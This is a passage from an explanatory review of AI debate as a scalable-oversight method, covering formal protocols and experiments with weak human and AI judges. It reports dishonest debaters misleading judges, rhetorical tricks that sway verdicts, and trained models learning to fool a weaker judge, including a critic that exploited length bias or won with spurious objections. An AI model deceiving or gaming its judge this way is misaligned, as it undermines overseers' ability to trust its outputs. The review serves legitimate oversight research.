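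Suppose the prover makes ten sub-claims and knows that one is false, but not which. The estimator can give each a 90 percent chance of being true. If the prover picks one and says that 90 percent is too low, it gains 0.1 when the sub-claim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 when it is false, so on average it gains nothing. An honest prover that knows all ten are true would gain 0.1 every time. The estimator can therefore defeat an obfuscated argument without finding the flaw.

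Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can do this on average over many questions, using an amount of computation comparable to the prover's. That amount grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims in each split, so each split must contain only a few.

This protection disadvantages some honest provers. Suppose the main claim needs all ten sub-claims, and all ten are true. A dishonest estimator can insist that exactly one is false without saying which. This lets it deny the main claim completely while understating the probability of each sub-claim by only 10 percentage points, so the prover may gain too little from correcting any one of them. The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only "stable" arguments, in which small errors in the parts cannot overturn the whole. For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, almost a sixth of all studies could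 be wrong without changing the majority. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are true, because it cannot distinguish them from false ones.

The guarantee also assumes that the prover commits to a strategy first and that the estimator then finds a good reply to that strategy. The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which invalidated its main theorem. A version from July 2026 corrects the error.

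### Checking a part at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) covers the same stable arguments with simpler rules and a stronger guarantee. The proposer splits its claim into sub-claims and states which are true. The challenger can win by showing that the argument depends too heavily on a few sub-claims. Otherwise, the challenger picks a sub-claim at random, giving more weight to those that matter more, and the debate continues on that sub-claim.

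Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it, and the proposer says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of the 66 do not. A challenger that picks one of the 66 at random has at least a 26 percent chance of choosing a paper that does not support the claim. If the judge can check each paper directly, sixteen such debates would expose the lie with more than 99 percent probability. If the proposer had said that only 50 papers support the claim, a single miscounted paper could change the result, and a random pick might have only a 2 percent chance of finding it, so the challenger can reject such an argument outright.

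The chance of catching a lie shrinks with each added level of sub-claims. With five levels and a one-in-four chance at each, a single debate will catch a lie with a probability of about 1 in 1,000, and it takes about 4,700 debates to be 99 percent sure of catching it. If each claim splits into 99 sub-claims, checking everything would mean answering about 9.5 billion questions.

Under these rules, honesty is a dominant strategy: it is a debater's best choice whatever its opponent does. The challenger does not have to adapt to a particular proposer, and the guarantee holds for each question, not just on average. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. They also prove that no protocol can check such an argument with fundamentally less work if it can use human judgement only by asking questions.

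### What a naive judge would still miss

In each of these protocols, the judge answers a narrow question about something she has been shown. She does not have to work out what a debater's silence means, so a naive judge could answer it if the rules make omissions false statements. For example, if the instructions for the caffeine review require the proposer to include every sound study, leaving one out is a faulty step that the challenger can point to.

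The two protocols that split claims are more vulnerable. Suppose another 60 papers contradict the claim, and the proposer leaves them all off its list of 99. Only 66 of 159 papers support the claim, so it is false. But every statement about the listed papers is true, so picking listed papers at random will not reveal a lie. Li and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the debaters and the judge agree in advance on how sub-claims combine, and that people can easily verify that a given set of sub-claims settles the question. A judge who takes the list at face value cannot verify that it settles the question. The challenger may know about the missing papers, but the rules do not let it present them.

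The judge could require the proposer to add a sub-claim that its list is complete. In this example, that would only lower the challenger's chance of picking a false sub-claim from 26 to about 20 percent. But the proposer would then have to break down the claim that no other papers exist, which is hard to do convincingly even when it is true. Letting the challenger produce a missing paper would be simpler. Barnes and Christiano met a similar problem when dishonest debaters made true statements that were misleading as a whole. They addressed it by letting the opponent move the debate to which answer those statements supported.

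A judge can also make mistakes about what she does see. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives guarantees that allow for such mistakes, but they apply to a person checking one model's answer rather than a debate. Using them requires estimates of how often a check passes a false claim and how often people carry out the check incorrectly. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proves within its own model that weak judges cannot reliably settle complex disputes between opponents. It proposes that the AI systems instead work together to resolve their disagreement or find the exact point that divides them, so that the judge only has to verify that point. However, systems that are trying to agree have less reason to expose each other's mistakes.

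## Experiments on AI debate with weak judges

The formal guarantees for debate assume a judge who usually answers her narrow question correctly. Experimenters have tested debate with human judges and with AI judges weaker than the debaters. Most experiments use plain debates of a few rounds, without the rules for splitting a claim into parts.

### What to compare debate with

To know whether a debate helped, an experimenter has to know how the judge would have done without it. The simplest comparison is a no-help baseline, in which the judge answers the question alone. The usual alternative is consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time, so a judge who always trusts the AI is also right half the time. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, designed consultancy as a worst case of training on human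 approval. In open consultancy, the AI picks its own answer, so a judge who always trusts it is right as often as the AI is.

The choice between these baselines can reverse a result. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19, first alone and then after three rounds with one AI adviser (consultancy) or two (debate). The advisers could cite scientific sources. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4 to 60.0 percent. The table breaks down the consultancy result by who was right to begin with.

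| Share of judges who ended up right | Consultant argued for the truth | Consultant argued for the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Judge was right at first | 89.6% | 49.3% |
| Judge was wrong at first | 74.7% | 18.9% |

A consultant arguing for the wrong answer persuaded half of the well-informed judges to abandon the right one. Overall, judges were right about 84 percent of the time after hearing a truthful consultant and 37 percent after hearing a misleading one. If the consultant had been right 90 percent of the time and judges had reacted the same way, they would have been right 79 percent of the time, more often than with debate. The two methods would be equally accurate if the consultant were right about 70 percent of the time. Comparing debate with assigned consultancy therefore tests whether debate protects a judge from an adviser who may be deceiving her, while comparing it with open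 consultancy tests whether debate is better than listening to an AI that is trying to be right.

Accepting the AI's answer every time is sometimes the hardest baseline to beat. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The participants could question an AI model they knew was right most of the time, and half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers. Those who read both arguments were right 73 percent of the time and the others 69 percent, which was not a significant difference. Always accepting the model's first answer would have scored 75 percent. Reading both arguments helped people on the questions the model got wrong, but it made them less willing to follow the model in general.

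### Stories the judge could not read

Early experiments mostly used questions about short stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and her co-authors tried this with human debaters who had one or two turns each. Neither version significantly improved judges' accuracy, according to the summary in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026).

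Michael and colleagues then hired members of New York University's debate team for longer debates, in which the judge could ask questions and decide when to stop. Judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent after a consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter than the consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage over consultancy.

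In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found an advantage with AI debaters too. They used a newer version of GPT-4, generated 16 versions of each argument, and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive.

| | AI judge | Human judge |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

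More persuasive debaters made the AI judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants, who argued alone, made it less accurate. Khan and colleagues found that debaters were more convincing when they argued for the right answer, and that this advantage grew with their skill. Greater skill helped consultants more when they argued for the wrong answer.

Both studies let debaters quote the story and showed the judge which quotations were genuine. In Khan and colleagues' study, a program compared each quotation with the text, and the judge was told to trust only those that matched. These verified quotations are close to the verifiable evidence in disclosure theory, although the argument around a quotation could still be false.

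The debaters also met most of the conditions in Milgrom and Roberts's argument. They wanted opposite verdicts and had read the same story, but they often lacked decisive proof. Michael and colleagues used only questions that a reader could not settle from a sentence or two, and the two debaters together could reveal at most about 1.8 percent of an average story per round. That may be one reason judges still got about one debate in six wrong.

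Their analysis of these mistakes is the best available evidence on omission. In 52 percent of the wrong consultancy verdicts, or about 14 of every 100 consultancies, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. In 46 percent of the wrong debate verdicts, or about 7 of every 100 debates, an honest debater missed an important argument or piece of evidence, despite having the text and a motive to correct the judge. In a third of the wrongly decided debates, the judge stopped before the debaters could respond to her final reasoning.

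### When the debaters have no secret text

If the judge can already see all the evidence, an opponent cannot help by disclosing more. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared debate with consultancy and direct answering, using weaker AI models as judges. Debate beat direct answering when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but results on other tasks were mixed. When the AI systems could choose which answer to defend, wrong answers convinced judges less often in debate than in consultancy.

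In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debates without a hidden text on human and AI judges. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. For example, a judge who thought supersonic aircraft had never existed would tend to accept false statements about how the United States had regulated them. About half the judges started with the correct general belief about their topic. Each judge answered, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and answered again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

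The five human experiments had 507 participants in total.

| What people did | Right at first | Right after the debate or consultancy | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned one consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
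| Read a debate, then discussed it with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Only the rise from 41.3 to 57.6 percent was statistically significant. That group started out less accurate than chance, so some of its gain could have come from people abandoning false beliefs without learning the truth. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, 53 of whom were right at the end. If all 92 had guessed at random, at least 53 would have been right about 9 percent of the time. The four debate groups together give stronger evidence for debate, since their average accuracy rose from about 49 to 58 percent.

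Discussion added little, but voting helped. When Carro and colleagues combined several judges' answers, weighted by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it.

They also ran more than 40 experiments with AI judges. The next table covers judges that received no instructions about what to believe.

| AI judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
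|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, a small open model | 72.3% | 47.5% |

GPT-5.2's gain was barely significant (p = 0.044), and Claude Sonnet 4's drop narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.068). Consultancy lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy by a similar amount, from 84.4 to 76.6 percent, so it may have had trouble with persuasive arguments in general. Gemma's drop was much larger and clearly significant.

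Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives a judge information she lacks. The AI judges had probably seen the relevant facts in training, so the debaters could tell them little that was new but had many chances to confuse them. In the story experiments, by contrast, judges could not have known the answer in advance.

The results were still mixed when the researchers instructed the AI judges to hold a true or false belief about each topic. Debate raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3 to 60.1 percent and left Claude Sonnet 4 at about 51 percent. The researchers told the judges both to keep to their assigned perspective and to change their minds if the reasons were strong enough, so some judges may have been following the instructions when they did not change their minds.

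Larger panels of AI judges did not do significantly better than smaller ones. Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve after discussing a debate, while seven-judge panels of different models improved from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. The mixed panels also had varied personas, which could account for some of the difference. No outside experts checked the statements the judges assessed.

### A critic the judge can check

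Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used a format closer to how developers might train an AI system. One model, the proposer, solves a problem and defends its solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is right. The baseline, open consultancy, uses the same proposer without a critic. No model has to defend an answer it thinks is wrong, and the judge can see the whole problem.

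The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles about finding the rule that turns one grid into another. Elasky and colleagues scored judges separately on how well they identified correct and incorrect solutions, then averaged the two scores. If 70 percent of solutions are correct, a judge who approves them all is 70 percent accurate but scores only about 41 out of 100 on this measure.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from adding a critic, in points | Share of correct verdicts that the judge had checked, without and with a critic |
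|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

(The first gain falls to 7.3 points when the judge gets simpler instructions, mainly because the baseline improves.)

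In the three pairings where the critic helped, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions. A useful critic might give an input that makes the program fail, which the judge could work through. A second consultant arguing for its own solution did not have the same effect on the programming problems, so extra computing alone does not explain the gain there. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds made no measurable difference.

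Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says. Neither condition held in the two pairings where debate failed. With only five pairings, it is hard to tell which condition matters more, or whether both simply reflect the judge's capability. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June 2026 account that adds mathematics problems, they describe a minimum level of capability that the judge must reach.

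The last column of the table shows a danger also seen in the market experiments, where competition made some buyers less careful. The gpt-oss judge checked most solutions when only the proposer argued, but usually just summarised what each side had said when a critic was also present. Whatever the reason, a judge that does this loses much of the benefit a critic could provide.

### Winning without being right

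An opposing debater also does not fully protect a judge from rhetoric. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and name the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as padding, jargon or a logical fallacy, while the other side's speeches stayed the same. The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right.

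People saw only manipulated debates that had already changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. The unmanipulated side also could not adapt its reply, whereas a real opponent could point out the trick. Only 30 percent of readers could tell which side had used a trick, and they were less likely than the others to choose that side.

Liu and colleagues also report that people were right 63 percent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. But the experiment used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so the difference could be because two of the stories were easier than the other two.

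Weaknesses like these matter more in training, where a model has many chances to learn what fools the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems, rewarding it whenever a weaker Gemini model accepted its answer. Without a critic, the judge accepted more answers as training went on, even though fewer were right. In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, rewarded when the judge rejected an answer, and the judge stayed reliable for much longer.

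Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent with a critic and 72.6 percent without one, compared with 77.3 percent when the researchers trained the model on the correct answers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues consider the small difference in the peaks less important than the fact that accuracy held up afterwards. Developers who do not know the right answers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so they cannot simply stop training at that point.

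The critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials its critiques grew longer until it won almost every time, because the judge favoured long statements. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this but left the critic less room to explain a real flaw. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think that without a restriction like this, training by debate would probably teach models to exploit the judge. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and co-authors, in which answers became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

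### Testing for naive inference

None of these experiments isolates naive inference. That would require a judge who draws the wrong conclusion from true but incomplete evidence, then changes her mind because an opponent supplies the missing evidence.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of withholding evidence. Rahman and colleagues' misleading consultants may have left things out, but they may also have made false claims or just sounded confident. Carro and colleagues' debaters relied on argument and had no shared set of documents from which to withhold anything. Elasky and colleagues' judges had the whole problem in front of them. Liu and colleagues built each side's opening speech from selected favourable facts, but never varied what the speech left out. Michael and colleagues come closest with their count of obscured evidence, but they classified mistakes after the event, so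 the count cannot show that a judge would have decided correctly if she had seen the missing passage.

Judges can also reach a wrong verdict when they have all the evidence. In Xu (2026), *Cherry-pick Override*, AI judges checked 150 claims for which the evidence pointed both ways, and none of it was hidden from them. Their instructions explained when to answer "conflicting", yet four judges gave a one-sided verdict on 21 to 48 percent of the claims. When Xu later asked whether the evidence conflicted, two of the judges recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the cases they had got wrong.

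A better test would use an invented dispute, so that AI judges could not know the answer from training. The dispute would come with a file of ten short documents, and each debater could show the judge only three. The judge would know both numbers, and a program would confirm that every document shown was genuine. Different judges would see different material.

| What the judge sees | What this measures |
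|---|---|
| All ten documents | Whether she understands the evidence |
| Three documents drawn at random | How she reads evidence that nobody selected |
| Three documents chosen by one debater | How far selection misleads her |
| The same three, and a question about what the other seven might contain | Whether a reminder is enough |
| The same three, and an opponent who disagrees but shows nothing | Whether disagreement is enough |
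| The same three, and the opponent's three without any argument | Whether the missing evidence is enough |
| The same three, and an opponent who shows three and argues | The full effect of a debate |

Some of the random draws would be as one-sided as a debater's selection, and a fully naive judge would reach the same estimate in both cases.

The remaining rows would show what corrects the judge's mistakes. Suppose judges are right 90 percent of the time when they see the whole file and 45 percent when they see only one debater's selection. Suppose also that their accuracy rises to 60 percent with a reminder, 50 percent when the opponent merely disagrees, and 85 percent when the opponent supplies documents, with or without any argument. Disclosure would then explain almost all of the improvement. If accuracy were instead 60 percent with the documents alone and 85 percent with a full debate,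 the opponent would mainly be helping judges understand the evidence.

The same experiment could test whether opponents find the information the judge needs. With ten documents, a capable AI debater would probably notice the one that undermines its rival's case. Repeating the test with a hundred and then a thousand documents would show how quickly that ability declines, and whether the rival can speed up the decline by choosing which documents to rely on.
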